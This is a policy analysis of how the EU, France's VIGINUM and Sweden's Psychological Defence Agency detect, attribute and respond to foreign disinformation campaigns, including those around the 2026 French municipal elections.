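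Finding the company does not always reveal the motive either. Roche told the deputies in April that VIGINUM had traced one operation to a private firm that seemed to be seeking advertising revenue. He added that open sources cannot always show who is behind such a firm. Accounts that stir up political arguments for profit can look much like accounts that do so for a client. Evidence of payments could settle the question, which is one reason the EEAS wants to connect its analysis with financial investigations and police work.

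Better operator security mainly affects the early steps of attribution. If operators register each site separately, use different servers and hide their own connections, a pivot that once took minutes may turn up nothing. Such precautions matter less for an established set, because operators can stop leaving new traces but cannot erase those analysts have already stored.

Clumsy translations and mistakes typical of Russian speakers used to give analysts hints about where a text came from, but a language model can easily correct both. The users behind the Burke Institute campaign asked ChatGPT to do that. Such clues were never strong proof, because Russian speakers live in many countries and an operator can fake a mistake, but they could help an analyst decide where to look first.

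Identifying the model that wrote a text rarely helps identify the user, since anyone can download the models suspected in Storm-1516's case. Identifying the model is also slow and imprecise. Icard and colleagues used a rewriting test that took an average of 95.5 hours of GPU time per model, and they found only a small average difference across thousands of articles.

An unusual model would be a better clue. The Insikt Group suspected the use of three models, two of which were versions of Llama 3 modified to remove the usual refusals. Fewer people use these versions than the original. Finding the same rare version on two networks would be some reason to connect them, but it would not identify who ran either one. Even an account with a hosted service such as ChatGPT may belong to a contractor or carry a false name.

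### Watching longer or exposing early

Exposing an operation early can disrupt it, but may also prevent investigators from tracing its source. Roche told the deputies in April that VIGINUM always faces this dilemma. While operators don't know they are being watched, each new post may contain a mistake that identifies them.

France usually prefers to watch influence campaigns, but during an election it informs the targeted candidates and then publishes quickly, even if it does not yet know who is responsible. It presumably does this because a covert operation depends on voters not knowing that it is foreign, and telling them after the vote is much less useful.

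Jean-Paul Lecoq, a left-wing deputy, raised the further problem that VIGINUM's investigation might last longer than the period in which candidates can challenge an election result in court. Roche answered that VIGINUM had published its findings on the 2026 municipal elections before completing its investigations, so candidates could still use them. This is a good answer for court challenges because, by Roche's account, a French election judge considers how far the interference affected the vote, given the margin between the candidates. The judge can do that without knowing who paid for the interference.

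Publishing without naming a culprit is therefore a reasonable compromise, but it reveals to operators which of their assets VIGINUM has found and leaves the public knowing only that someone abroad interfered. People may then guess who was responsible, or accuse the government of protecting a friendly state, as Le Gall did.

Deciding whether to publish early should be easier when the set is already known. VIGINUM kept linking new operations to Storm-1516 after its May 2025 report, so exposure had not stopped analysts from recognising it. With a new set, the first few servers and accounts may be the only way to trace the source, and publishing early could permanently remove it.

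## Has the EU's Rapid Alert System raised alarms in time?

There is no clear public evidence that the Rapid Alert System has ever raised an alarm. The EU launched it in March 2019 so that governments could warn each other about a disinformation campaign within hours and respond together. The European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) reports that the system had issued no alerts by September 2020, and no later alert is publicly known. Officials mostly use it to exchange information, which many of them find valuable. The European External Action Service, which runs the system, does not appear to publish usage figures.

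### How an alert would reach governments

The idea for the Rapid Alert System came from an EU action plan of December 2018, which aimed partly to protect the European elections of May 2019. The first hours after disinformation appears are "critical for detecting, analysing and responding to it", according to the plan. Eunews (2024) reported that Lutz Güllner of the EEAS described the last 72 hours before a vote as the most sensitive, because many voters decide then and disinformation is most concentrated.

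The system consists of an online platform and a network of national contact points, one for each member state (28 at the launch, including the United Kingdom). In a factsheet from that month, the EEAS (2019) explained that governments and EU institutions would contribute information, with the EEAS as facilitator. They could then warn the public, report serious cases to social media companies, or agree on a joint response or attribution. According to an EEAS privacy notice, an alert function for urgent cases sends text messages to contact points who have given a mobile number, and only emails to the rest. Representatives of the G7 countries and NATO staff also take part.

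The Rapid Alert System relies on governments and EU bodies to detect campaigns. An alert can go out only if one of them decides to share what it knows and officials judge the campaign serious enough.

That last judgement is hard because the criterion was vague. When the auditors examined the system, an alert required a campaign with "transnational significant impact", meaning a targeted attack on several countries, but the definition gave no number for "significant". Suppose one campaign gets 50,000 views in each of three countries, and another gets 5 million in a single country. The second could do much more damage, but only the first could qualify for an alert, and officials have no threshold for deciding whether 150,000 views is enough. Under this definition, the fake Bournazel site in Paris would not have justified an alert however many Parisians had seen it.

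The system's founders also hoped that governments would attribute campaigns jointly, which was never likely to happen within hours because attribution can take months. But slow attribution does not explain the lack of alerts, since governments can warn each other that something suspicious is spreading without knowing who is behind it.

### What the auditors found in 2020

The auditors covered the period from December 2018 to September 2020. They surveyed the contact points of all 27 remaining member states, and every one replied. They also studied documents and platform statistics, and met EU officials, national authorities, NATO, social media companies, fact-checkers and academics. Their audit is still the most thorough outside examination of the system, but it predates VIGINUM and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, so it provides little evidence of how the system works now that those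 units can contribute.

The EEAS had built an alert mechanism by then, but nobody had activated it or tested whether the system could coordinate attribution. Most of the activity on the platform came from about a third of the member states and a small core of users. Use peaked around the May 2019 elections and again in the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdowns. By the end of August 2020, it had settled at about half its May level.

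The number of actively engaged users had also been falling steadily since the 2019 elections. The total number of users dropped sharply twice because the EEAS had begun to deactivate accounts that nobody had used for more than three months, but these drops still reflect a loss of interest.

The EEAS told the auditors that activity in the system rose and fell because of events such as elections. That is reasonable for a system meant for urgent campaigns, but it does not explain why two thirds of the member states did so little even at busy times. The EEAS agreed that the less active states could do more. The auditors did not establish why these states were inactive, but many probably had no specialised unit and therefore little to report.

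It is unclear whether the system should have issued an alert in those 18 months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said after the 2019 elections that no large-scale covert interference operation had yet come to light. If there was none, officials were right not to send an alert. The pandemic is harder to judge, because false claims spread in every member state at once and officials used the platform heavily but still sent no alert. Much of that material came from ordinary people rather than foreign operators, so it may not have counted as a targeted attack. The threshold is so vague that outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied it correctly.

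The auditors also found that the EEAS had set the system up on time, and most of the people they consulted thought it filled an important gap by creating a community of specialists. Contact points said it let them share information, learn from each other and improve their own work. But these are the opinions of people who help to run the system. The auditors found no evidence that the shared information had led to substantial policy changes in any member state, and governments did not agree on a definition of disinformation.

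Part of the problem was that people wanted different things from the system. When it launched, with elections approaching, its main purpose was to send alerts in real time. The EEAS team that ran it mainly wanted to bring specialists together, which no EU mechanism had done before. After 18 months, the system had made a reasonable start on bringing specialists together but had not yet sent an alert in real time.

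The Rapid Alert System's work with social media companies was even harder to judge. The action plan expected the companies to give contact points timely information, especially during elections, but there was no agreed procedure, and the EEAS did not count the cases it flagged to them. (The similarly named Rapid Response System is a separate channel.) The EEAS told the auditors that it had never intended to formalise this cooperation, but it accepted their recommendation to propose a framework by mid-2022. It also agreed to ask member states why they took so little part, and to use the system for joint responses, as the plan had intended.

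### What has happened since

The EEAS used the system more actively around the European elections of June 2024. In its activity report for that year, the EEAS (2025) says it set up a working group to share information about the elections quickly and informally, and held regular calls. In April, the EEAS and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, a research and training centre in Helsinki, ran a simulation for the contact points. The European Commission also mentions a joint session with the EU's network of national election authorities.

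The EEAS says the system enabled "early warning and coordinated responses" that year. But its account of the elections describes meetings and preparations, and gives no example of a warning that reached a government in time for it to act. Alerts go privately to officials, so a timely warning could have gone out without the public hearing of it.

The best-documented case of the system helping with a particular campaign concerns Doppelganger, the Russian operation that copies newspaper websites. The Baltic Times' *EEAS, 11 member states stand up to Russia's attempts* reports a joint statement in which the EEAS and 11 member states said they had used the Rapid Alert System to share effective measures and their experience of applying national and EU law. This could be very useful, for instance if one government had found a legal way to get the copied sites suspended. It was also the kind of coordinated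 response the system's founders had wanted, although 16 member states were not part of it. But the statement came after the EU had imposed further sanctions over Doppelganger in December 2024, more than two years after researchers first exposed the campaign, so by then the system was helping governments manage a problem they already knew about.

Smaller groups have also published findings together. The EEAS and the Spanish authorities exposed a Russian network called False Façade in April 2024. In 2025 the EEAS, VIGINUM and the British Foreign Office published a joint report on African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates in Africa. The EEAS does not credit the Rapid Alert System with either report. Joint exposure seems to happen when two or three capable partners choose to work together, and one of them, Britain, is no longer in the EU.

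In its activity report for 2025, the EEAS (2026) describes workshops and advanced training for the analysts who use the system. An event with NATO brought together more government analysts of foreign manipulation than any previous event. The EEAS and VIGINUM also agreed to use the same framework, the information manipulation set, to describe persistent operations. The shared framework at least partly addresses one of the auditors' complaints, because governments can compare warnings much more easily when they use terms in the same way.

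In 2025 the EEAS launched another early-warning body, the Situational Awareness Hub, which turns data analysis and open-source investigations into warnings and triggers agreed responses. The Hub could compensate for the Rapid Alert System's dependence on governments to notice and report campaigns. But it is an internal EEAS mechanism, and it is unclear how quickly its warnings reach national contact points.

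The main outside review since the audit is *Rapport d'information sur le bouclier européen de la démocratie*, by two French senators (Marie and Morin-Desailly, 2026). It finds the Rapid Alert System useful for connecting contact points and coordinating governments' public statements, but of little operational value for detecting or analysing campaigns. This assessment is one paragraph in a long report and includes no new data on use, but it comes from a country whose own unit would be among the best placed to benefit from the system.

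They also recommend reviewing the threshold for early-warning mechanisms so that governments can actually use them. Their main complaint about a very high threshold seems to concern a different tool, the Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism, which lets the Commission and national authorities recommend special measures in a grave emergency. But almost six years after the auditors finished their work, the conditions for issuing an alert still draw complaints.

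### Warning the public through EUvsDisinfo

The EEAS publishes much more about its public warnings. Since 2015 it has run EUvsDisinfo, a website and database that collects and rebuts pro-Kremlin disinformation. The database held more than 9,700 cases in October 2020 and more than 19,500 by the end of 2025. The EEAS says the project's content reached about 20.3 million people in 2023, at least 38.8 million in 2024 and over 40 million in 2025. It attributes the 2024 increase largely to posting more material on more social networks. These figures do not show whether people believed the rebuttals or saw them before the original claims.

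The European Court of Auditors also noted that some of the cases posed no threat to EU democracies, so the number of cases doesn't show how many threats were averted. The project's best-known mistake was to attribute Russian disinformation to a Dutch publication, for which the Dutch parliament censured it in 2018. Such an accusation from the EU's diplomatic service can damage a publication's reputation.

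The auditors asked whether a public authority should run EUvsDisinfo at all, or whether a civil society organisation should take it over. The EEAS had claimed that the project was independent and did not represent the EU's official position, but in its reply it also called the project "clearly anchored in the EEAS role and activities", which is difficult to reconcile with that claim. However, the EEAS has the language skills and regional knowledge the work requires, and many people told the auditors that the project had raised awareness of Russian disinformation.

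I think the auditors' doubts are strongest where the database covers European media. An independent organisation could make the same mistake about a Dutch publication, but readers would be less likely to take it for an official accusation. Moving the project there would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the organisation would probably still need public money. The objection is much weaker when EUvsDisinfo answers a claim by the Russian government, since diplomatic services routinely reply to foreign governments.

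### The Democracy Shield and its Centre

On 12 November 2025, the Commission and the EEAS's head, Kaja Kallas, presented the European Democracy Shield, the EU's latest attempt to coordinate its defences. Its roughly fifty measures range from a network of fact-checkers to guidance on AI in elections. Marie and Morin-Desailly found that it relies mostly on existing bodies and rules and does not necessarily add money. They quote Luise Quaritsch of the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, who concluded that most of the measures were promises to strengthen voluntary coordination, write non-binding guidelines or reinforce existing laws.

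The main new element is the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which opened on 24 February 2026. It helps governments share methods and train staff, and supports the countries with the least experience. It does not monitor debate inside member states. The Centre is part of the Commission's communication department, although France had wanted it under the EEAS or the Council, where member states' governments meet. Marie and Morin-Desailly agree with France, partly because the EEAS already runs the Rapid Alert System, and they fear that the Centre will remain a communications exercise.

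The two senators struggled to find out how many people worked at the Centre. Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on the Shield, put the figure at five or six. The Centre told them that 15 people contributed part-time, two had worked there full-time since mid-June, and ten more would join them. Both answers could be right, because if the 15 each spent a quarter of their time on the Centre, they would amount to fewer than four full-time staff, or about six with the other two. VIGINUM has the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. The Centre described itself as "now fully operational", although it still had only an interim head.

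By the summer the Centre had produced little that would help a government in an emergency. The French government told the senators that the Centre had coordinated just one exercise, a tabletop discussion in March. France was leading a working group on common definitions and methods, and Sweden was leading one on training. The Centre was also preparing a guide to the EU rules that apply to elections. None of this work is itself a warning, though it could make later warnings easier to share.

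In October the Centre opened some of its projects to countries that hope to join the EU, including Moldova and Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up democratic resilience drive, extending it to candidate nations* (2026). These countries can take part in crisis exercises and work on shared detection methods.

Critics disagree about whether the Centre needs more power or just better organisation. In June 2026 the European Parliament's special committee called for binding legislation to give the Centre a clear mandate and its own budget. The committee also objected that participation is voluntary, which could leave some countries less protected than others. Estonia and Romania have complained that the Shield does little more than coordinate what already exists. Marie and Morin-Desailly also want a clearer mandate and more staff, but would limit the Centre to coordination so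 that it does not interfere with national units such as VIGINUM.

France can take this position because it already has a capable unit. A country without one has little for the Centre to coordinate, and training its officials will take time. Brillant told French senators in November 2025 that he was pleased the Centre would help interested countries create similar units. In July 2026 he said the Centre was broadly on the right track. If enough countries build such units, they should have more to share through the Rapid Alert System, which would improve it more than another platform would.

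The senators also propose a database of foreign manipulation at the Centre, so that officials can judge a threat quickly and activate the Rapid Alert System if needed. Comparing a new campaign with earlier ones could help officials apply the vague threshold. But the EEAS already records hundreds of incidents a year in a standard format. Unless the two databases were closely connected, the proposal would add to the duplication that the senators criticise.

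Another objection is that the Centre could be misused. TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026), a brief from a network of European research institutes, warns of "illiberal co-optation" of the Shield. For instance, a government that was weakening its own democracy could use the language of resilience against its critics. This risk is a good reason to give the Centre clear limits, and it complicates the demand for more power.

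The Centre is also setting up a Stakeholder Platform where researchers, fact-checkers, media organisations and other civil society groups can exchange expertise with public authorities. Sarnatska (2026), in *Brussels Is Planning the Platform Ukraine Already Built*, argues that the Centre will succeed only if this platform serves people who do the practical work, rather than producing reports. She wants Ukrainian civil society to help design it. The European Commission's *The Centre opens a call for independent stakeholders* (2026) announced the call for members on 19 November. The call invites stakeholders "in the European Union", which seems to leave out organisations based only in Ukraine.

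Applications close on 17 January 2027, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience platform* (2026) reports that the platform should start work in the spring. France elects its next president at about the same time, so the platform will probably start too late to help much with a vote that foreign operators are already targeting.

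## How did France's system perform in the 2026 municipal elections?

VIGINUM detected four foreign operations around the French municipal elections of 15 and 22 March 2026, and none of them seems to have reached many voters. Officials warned the targeted candidates and published early findings during the campaign. They took much longer to explain the attack on the left-wing party La France Insoumise (LFI). Most of the evidence that the system worked comes from the officials who ran it.

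### A network set up in advance

On 7 January 2026, France set up an election protection network, the Réseau de coordination et de protection des élections. As Pédech explains, it brings together VIGINUM, the Interior Ministry, the government's general secretariat, the media regulator Arcom, the campaign finance commission and VIGINUM's ethics committee. Nicolas Roche, the secretary general for defence and national security, chairs it.

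Roche told deputies in April that the network had borrowed three principles from Canada: start early, meet routinely and publish what you find. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, officials consulted the parliamentary groups in December and January, before there was anything to announce. The network began regular meetings in late January and met weekly from early February. At each meeting, members checked whether VIGINUM had detected an operation and, if so, decided how to respond. Every Friday they published a bulletin on VIGINUM's findings, even when it had found nothing. They had published eleven by 28 April.

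VIGINUM told the affected candidates and parties about an operation before publishing anything about it. It also reported fake accounts to the platforms and fake websites to the domain registry AFNIC. Roche said the platforms cooperated better than they do outside election periods, and he thought the weekly bulletin had probably helped. This is plausible, since a platform that ignored a report might have to explain why when the next bulletin came out.

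AFNIC was of limited use because it can only suspend .fr addresses. The six websites that VIGINUM connected to the attack on LFI had addresses ending in .com, .org or .eu.

Arcom had its own plan for protecting the vote online. Its review of the elections noted the risks of increasingly intense online debate in a local campaign with high national stakes. It also recorded fewer complaints than in 2020, but this is weak evidence about covert operations because people can only complain about what they notice.

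Two days after the second round, while VIGINUM was still investigating, a speaker quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Troisième séance du mardi 24 mars 2026* (2026) said the network had worked well before and during the vote.

### Three of the four operations

The operation against Pierre-Yves Bournazel in Paris was the simplest. Storm-1516 copied his campaign website and added false promises. VIGINUM already knew Storm-1516 well. In a paper dated April, the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan described an attack on several candidates as attributable to Russian actors.

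Matryoshka, the other pro-Russian operation, distributed fake news reports about the elections with the branding of BFM TV, RTL, *Le Monde*, Euronews and NewsGuard, an American company that investigates disinformation. Pédech writes that VIGINUM noticed one of the two pro-Russian operations in February 2025, more than a year before the vote, but does not specify which one.

VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told Pédech that the operators of these two sets want people to talk about them, so that voters become less sure what is true. She said they are not really trying to convince anyone of their stories. If she is right, a weekly public bulletin has a small drawback, because it also gets people talking about the two sets.

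Hydras Danbau was new to VIGINUM. It used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 French-language websites to spread divisive material. Most of this material was about national and international news, but some targeted candidates. Roche said VIGINUM had traced one operation to a private company with apparently commercial aims, and that operation was almost certainly Hydras Danbau. He said a bulletin had already covered the case, so it was public by 28 April at the latest.

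Dhiver said a company can make money from divisive content through automated advertising, the payments that platforms make to popular creators, and the sale of accounts once they have an audience. She said this kind of interference was clearly accelerating. Such a company uses the election mainly to attract clicks, so it may be easier to deter than a state. A platform could remove the motive by cutting off the payments.

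Dhiver did not mention AI in connection with any of these three operations. Storm-1516 and Matryoshka both use AI elsewhere, but copying a campaign website does not require it. The clearest evidence of AI in the municipal campaign comes from Rokh Solis, the operation against LFI.

### How Rokh Solis worked

Rokh Solis smeared three LFI candidates: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. Its websites and Facebook pages accused Delogu and Piquemal of serious crimes, in material that VIGINUM judged manifestly inaccurate or misleading. They attacked Guiraud over his pro-Palestinian positions.

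The operators also staged a quarrel between two fake groups. One of their websites, L'Alternative 2026, posed as a voting guide for Muslims and recommended 108 left-wing candidates, most of them from LFI. Pages using the name of Forsane Alizza, a dissolved Islamist group, praised the guide. A fictitious Catholic nationalist movement then warned the public about it. Someone who saw either side could conclude that LFI had made a pact with Islamists, without seeing a direct attack on the party.

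The operation included leaflets on walls in Marseille, with a QR code leading to the "Sophie" blog. VIGINUM matched photographs of them to five locations. The operators also paid a press-release service to place an article promoting the voting guide on genuine websites, including that of the Associated Press.

The operators used AI at several stages. They made the logo and illustrations for the voting guide with Google's Gemini and left its name in an image file. Many of the fake accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. VIGINUM also found web tools on servers linked to Blackcore, the Israeli company it came to suspect. One appeared to generate personas, and another seemed to use a language model to turn a topic into search terms and then find the main Facebook groups about it.

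The group-finding tool matters because generating text does not find an audience for it. Fake accounts connected to Rokh Solis joined several French political groups on Facebook on 7 September 2025, six months before the vote. On 23 February 2026, some of them joined a group for Arabs in Toulouse and another for Muslims in Marseille. The operators could therefore get their accounts into suitable communities, but there is little sign that anyone there listened to them.

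They were also careless. They misspelled Delogu's name as "Delgou" in a Facebook address, an email address and two account names. Someone also uploaded what appears to be a screenshot of their own desktop to the Sophie blog, revealing some of the software they used and a date format unusual in France.

### From the first attacks to the report

One of the targeted deputies says the attacks began on 19 February 2026. That day, the operators created the Sophie page on Facebook and registered the last of their four main websites. The day counts in the table start from that date.

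| Date | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 9–19 February 2026 | The operators register four websites | – |
| 19 February | The attacks begin, by the deputy's account | 0 |
| 5 March | VIGINUM carries out its first analysis of the Sophie account on X | 14 |
| 9 March | VIGINUM raises the alarm, and *Le Monde* reveals part of the campaign | 18 |
| 15 March | First round | 24 |
| 22 March | Second round | 31 |
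| 28 April | Roche tells deputies to expect the network's full report in May | 68 |
| 13 May | Reuters reports that France is investigating Blackcore | 83 |
| 11 June | VIGINUM publishes its technical report | 112 |

Voters waited less than 112 days for a warning. They could read about the operation six days before the first round, and VIGINUM publicly recognised the attacks on the three candidates well before it published its technical report. But before voting, voters had no official indication of who might be responsible, and they did not have the evidence connecting the three smears to the fake voting guide.

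VIGINUM might have caught the operation much earlier. In October 2025, members and staff of the far-right Rassemblement National received threatening WhatsApp messages signed "Forsane Alizza", which the news site Atlantico reported on 8 October. Five days later, 39 fake accounts posted links to a Forsane Alizza website under a Facebook post by Julien Odoul, one of the party's deputies. VIGINUM later connected that website to Rokh Solis.

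VIGINUM cannot collect private WhatsApp messages, but the comments on Odoul's page were public. The agency may have investigated them at the time without publishing anything. If it did not, it missed a chance to spot the operation about five months earlier. The October episode also shows that the same operators targeted parties at both ends of French politics, a fact often missing from complaints about the municipal campaign.

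The operators deleted most of their central personas soon after *Le Monde*'s article came out, so VIGINUM could not analyse the pages about Guiraud as fully as the others. Blackcore's website disappeared after further press articles in May.

### Who was behind it?

Dhiver told Pédech that several technical details allowed VIGINUM to say that an actor in Israel was involved. She was more careful about Blackcore, saying only that Rokh Solis "could" share characteristics with the company's activity. VIGINUM did not identify a sponsor.

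The case for a connection with Blackcore is based mostly on shared infrastructure. Analysts found that part of the company's website used the same server as two other domains, which led to the tools for generating personas and finding groups. One of the domains also shared a mail server with a fake Palestinian charity. Accounts on X that behaved like the Rokh Solis commenters had promoted the charity. Between January and May 2026, some accounts of the same kind posted about 1,400 comments aimed mainly at Scotland's first minister and his party.

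In its sales material, Blackcore claimed to control 1,600 fake accounts across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and offered to place them in online communities. It had an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, but VIGINUM had already seen fake accounts join groups in this way.

None of this proves that Blackcore's staff ran the attack. The company does not seem to be legally registered, and the servers led to several other Israeli technology businesses, any of which could have built the tools for somebody else to use. VIGINUM was not entirely consistent about its confidence. It wrote in a chapter title that an Israeli company was "probably" behind the campaigns, but in the chapter itself that it could not yet identify the company with sufficient confidence.

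Monnier goes further in an article title, accusing Elnet, a pro-Israel organisation, of trying to stifle the candidates. VIGINUM found that fake accounts in the network had also reposted Elnet's material, but this does not prove the accusation, because the accounts could have done so without Elnet's knowledge.

### Did the state hold back the findings?

LFI deputies suspected the government was reluctant to accuse anyone in Israel. When the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, defended the network in parliament, the deputy Marie Mesmeur called out to ask where the report was, according to the Assemblée nationale's record.

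On 20 May, the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* alleged more specifically that the report had been redacted and shelved. Cerez (2026) relayed the claim in *L'État renâclerait à faire la lumière sur les ingérences israéliennes*. The network's members had reportedly discussed the report on 5 May, and nothing had come out since. VIGINUM had also reportedly given France's foreign and domestic intelligence services a fuller document about Blackcore.

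Officials had already offered an innocent explanation at the April hearing when they said that an unfamiliar set can take two and a half months to trace. Two and a half months from the first analysis on 5 March would have ended about 20 May, the day the allegation appeared. VIGINUM published three weeks later.

Most of the delay is therefore consistent with the officials' explanation. The claim that the report would stay unpublished was wrong, although the publicity may have contributed to its release. The claim about redaction is harder to judge because outsiders would need to compare the published version with the earlier draft. A fuller version for the intelligence services is not suspicious in itself, since their job is to take attribution further than VIGINUM can.

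VIGINUM also publicly named Blackcore, described its tools and mapped its connections to other companies. A government determined to protect the company would probably have left much of this out. But critics could reasonably complain about the timing, because Roche had promised the network's report in May and the public first learned about the suspected company from journalists.

The network's structure makes such suspicions hard to dispel. The cabinet appoints its chair, a civil servant, and the investigating service is under the prime minister. Roche himself told the deputies that France had to decide how independent the arrangement should be in 2027, and he mentioned the commission that supervises presidential campaigns as a possible model.

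### What "limited visibility" means

Roche said the four or five operations had rather low visibility and achieved little for the effort their operators put in. Dhiver said they had failed to spread beyond their own accounts and sites. She partly credited the network, because VIGINUM had shared technical details with platforms and publicly exposed the operations.

VIGINUM assesses visibility partly with the Vigiscore, which Roche described as an indicator of how visible and viral an operation is, including whether it has spread to several platforms. The score leaves out view counts, so it doesn't measure how many people saw an operation's content. An operation like Rokh Solis, with accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, could score quite high for spread and still have hardly any real readers. Roche gave no scores for the individual operations when he introduced the measure.

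The more detailed evidence on Rokh Solis does support the finding. VIGINUM found only five shares of the voting guide on social media. A Facebook page impersonating a child-protection charity posted three false claims about Piquemal and got no reactions. The Sophie account on X dropped from 416 followers on 5 March to 13 on 8 March, probably because X had suspended the others. Nine of the remaining 13 belonged to a network of fake accounts, so at most four were genuine.

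There are reasons for caution. The fictitious Catholic movement's TikTok account had 112,500 followers and posted a video warning them about the voting guide. Many of those followers may have been abroad or fake, because the account had previously posted anti-Muslim videos in English. Nobody knows how many passers-by saw the leaflets in Marseille, either.

Removal was also less complete than Roche's April account might suggest. He said platforms and AFNIC had rapidly disrupted the infrastructure of the main operations. But at least 39 Facebook accounts had spread Rokh Solis material to groups, and in June VIGINUM could confirm that only about 20 of them were gone. Some of the others had new names, possibly for use in later operations.

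The finding also depends on which operations count as attacks on the municipal elections. In early February, Storm-1516 published a fake story linking President Macron to Jeffrey Epstein under the name of a real reporter from *Le Parisien*. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that the story had over a million views before the fake site went down later the same day. VIGINUM did not include it among the four municipal operations, presumably because it concerned Macron rather than the local vote, but voters who saw it six weeks before the election would not have separated the two so clearly.

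Some politicians think officials exaggerate the problem. At the April hearing, Sylvie Josserand of the Rassemblement National quoted a VIGINUM publication's estimate that false information takes up 0.16 percent of the time the French spend on media. She argued that such a small share could hardly swing elections.

This finding tempers the more alarming claims about disinformation, but it is not conclusive. A national average can obscure a concentrated attack on one candidate in one town, where a few hundred votes may decide the result. Brillant estimates that most of the material in foreign operations is true but misused, so a measure of false information would miss it.

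Officials also differed slightly on what they could conclude. Dhiver said the operations were not the kind that would have distorted the information available to citizens during the campaign. Roche said VIGINUM had neither the technical means nor the legal authority to judge whether interference had altered the fairness of a vote, and that only an election judge could do so. Dhiver was talking about information and Roche about the fairness of the vote, but Dhiver's assessment would still not help a losing candidate who went to court.

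### What has to change for 2027

Roche thought the arrangement for the municipal elections was fairly good, but doubted it would be enough for the 2027 elections, when he expected a much larger threat. Analysts, platforms and the weekly meeting could handle the four or five operations against the municipal elections. By October, the interior minister was already counting about a hundred against the presidential election. Even if he was dividing the activity into smaller operations, VIGINUM will probably have to choose which ones to investigate first.

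Roche also named two weaknesses in the law. The urgent court procedure against false information was unavailable for the municipal vote, and it also excludes elections to the Sénat and in New Caledonia, which he called obvious targets. The electoral code punishes some attempts to mislead voters, but he called the penalties ridiculously low. Heavier penalties would do little to deter operators in Moscow, but they might deter people in France who help them.

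Roche put more weight on using existing law and thought the state could be much more aggressive in taking cases to court. In January the justice minister had sent prosecutors and courts two circulars about information manipulation. But a prosecution requires proof about particular people, and VIGINUM still did not have that proof for Rokh Solis in June.

The Haut-commissariat made a broader criticism in April, calling VIGINUM essential but "only reactive". This is a little harsh on a network that started work two months before the vote, but it is right about VIGINUM itself, which can only respond to operations that already exist. In February, the government published a 2026–2030 strategy against foreign information manipulation, partly to address this limitation. Its goals are to make the public more resilient, involve platforms and AI services, strengthen detection and attribution, and work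 with other countries. A public consultation on the strategy drew nearly 5,000 contributions.

The strategy included a promise of an academy to teach people about information manipulation. The academy now has a section on SGDSN's *Viginum* page, covering public awareness, training and work with universities. Such education may help in the long run but is unlikely to change much by spring 2027.

The government announced more immediate steps after the June report. On 11 June the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, met the political parties and then outlined possible measures, according to franceinfo's *Sébastien Lecornu évoque des "menaces lourdes" d'ingérences sur la présidentielle* (2026). CNews' *Des «menaces lourdes» sur la présidentielle* (2026) quotes him on the prospect of "heavy threats" to the presidential election. Two weeks later, Paquette's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026) reported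 that Lecornu had decided to give VIGINUM more resources. This should help VIGINUM handle the number of cases if it can recruit and train analysts in time.

VIGINUM is also preparing a plan to protect the presidential election, and France began this work before the campaign started, according to Zazoom's *Disinformazione e voto il piano di Viginum per proteggere le elezioni francesi* (2026).

The legal changes are less certain. On 20 October, six months before the vote, the Sénat was still examining a government bill to strengthen the tools against foreign interference. David reported that senators thought the bill did not go far enough.

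## How has Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency performed?

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency has trained hundreds of officials, and its forecast for the 2026 election was roughly right. There is little evidence on whether the agency has made Swedes harder to manipulate. It is also difficult to judge how well it detects campaigns, because journalists and private researchers produced much of the public evidence about interference in that election.

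### Psychological defence as a method

Psychological defence aims to limit the harm from campaigns that nobody manages to stop. Besides monitoring campaigns, the agency trains others to cope with them, so that a council's press officer who recognises a foreign smear against her town, for example, can answer it without waiting for Stockholm. The training is part of Sweden's "total defence", under which the whole country prepares to resist an attack. Sörensen and Pamment put the number of organisations involved at around 500, including companies and voluntary groups, which is far more than the agency could look after individually.

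The agency offers courses at three levels. The basic course covers the techniques that foreign powers use and how to counter them. The implementation course teaches participants to write a report on a suspected influence operation and send it to the right authority. The advanced course covers how to prepare a whole organisation to prevent, detect and counter such operations. If the training works, it should also help with detection, since the agency will hear from people who know what is normal in their own town or profession.

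The results of training are harder to measure than account removals. An analyst can check that a platform has closed 50 fake accounts, but there is no record when training leads an official to ignore a provocation or a voter not to share a video. People may also have become more careful for other reasons, such as news coverage of the war in Ukraine.

A course can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling true stories from false ones. Suppose that the share of false stories participants believe falls from 40 percent before a course to 25 percent afterwards, while the share of true stories they believe falls from 80 to 65 percent. They now fall for fewer fakes, but the gap is still 40 percentage points, so they are no better at telling the two apart. Their greater scepticism of all stories would suit an operator who wants voters to distrust the news. A good test would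 therefore measure belief in both true and false stories before and after the course, and compare the participants with similar people who had not taken it.

### The campaigns of 2022 and 2023

The Psychological Defence Agency says two major influence campaigns targeted Sweden in 2022 and 2023. The first accused social services of kidnapping Muslim children. It distorted a law, known as LVU, that allows the authorities to take at-risk children into care without their parents' consent. The story was already spreading on Arabic-language social media when the agency opened in January 2022. In February, the government and the agency publicly rejected it as disinformation.

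That was a fairly quick response for an agency in its second month, but it came after the story had found an audience. The story was also difficult to rebut because some of the parents in the videos had lost custody of their children, and confidentiality rules prevented social services from explaining individual cases. Officials could describe the law but not show why a particular family's account was wrong or incomplete.

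The second campaign exploited real events. On 28 June 2023, Salwan Momika, an Iraqi refugee, burned pages of a Quran outside a Stockholm mosque. Protesters stormed the Swedish embassy in Baghdad on 20 July. On 26 July, four weeks after Momika's protest, the minister for civil defence, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, said that Russia-backed actors were spreading the false claim that the Swedish state supported such burnings. An earlier burning in January had already caused anger abroad. Analysts may have noticed the campaigns well before officials warned the public.

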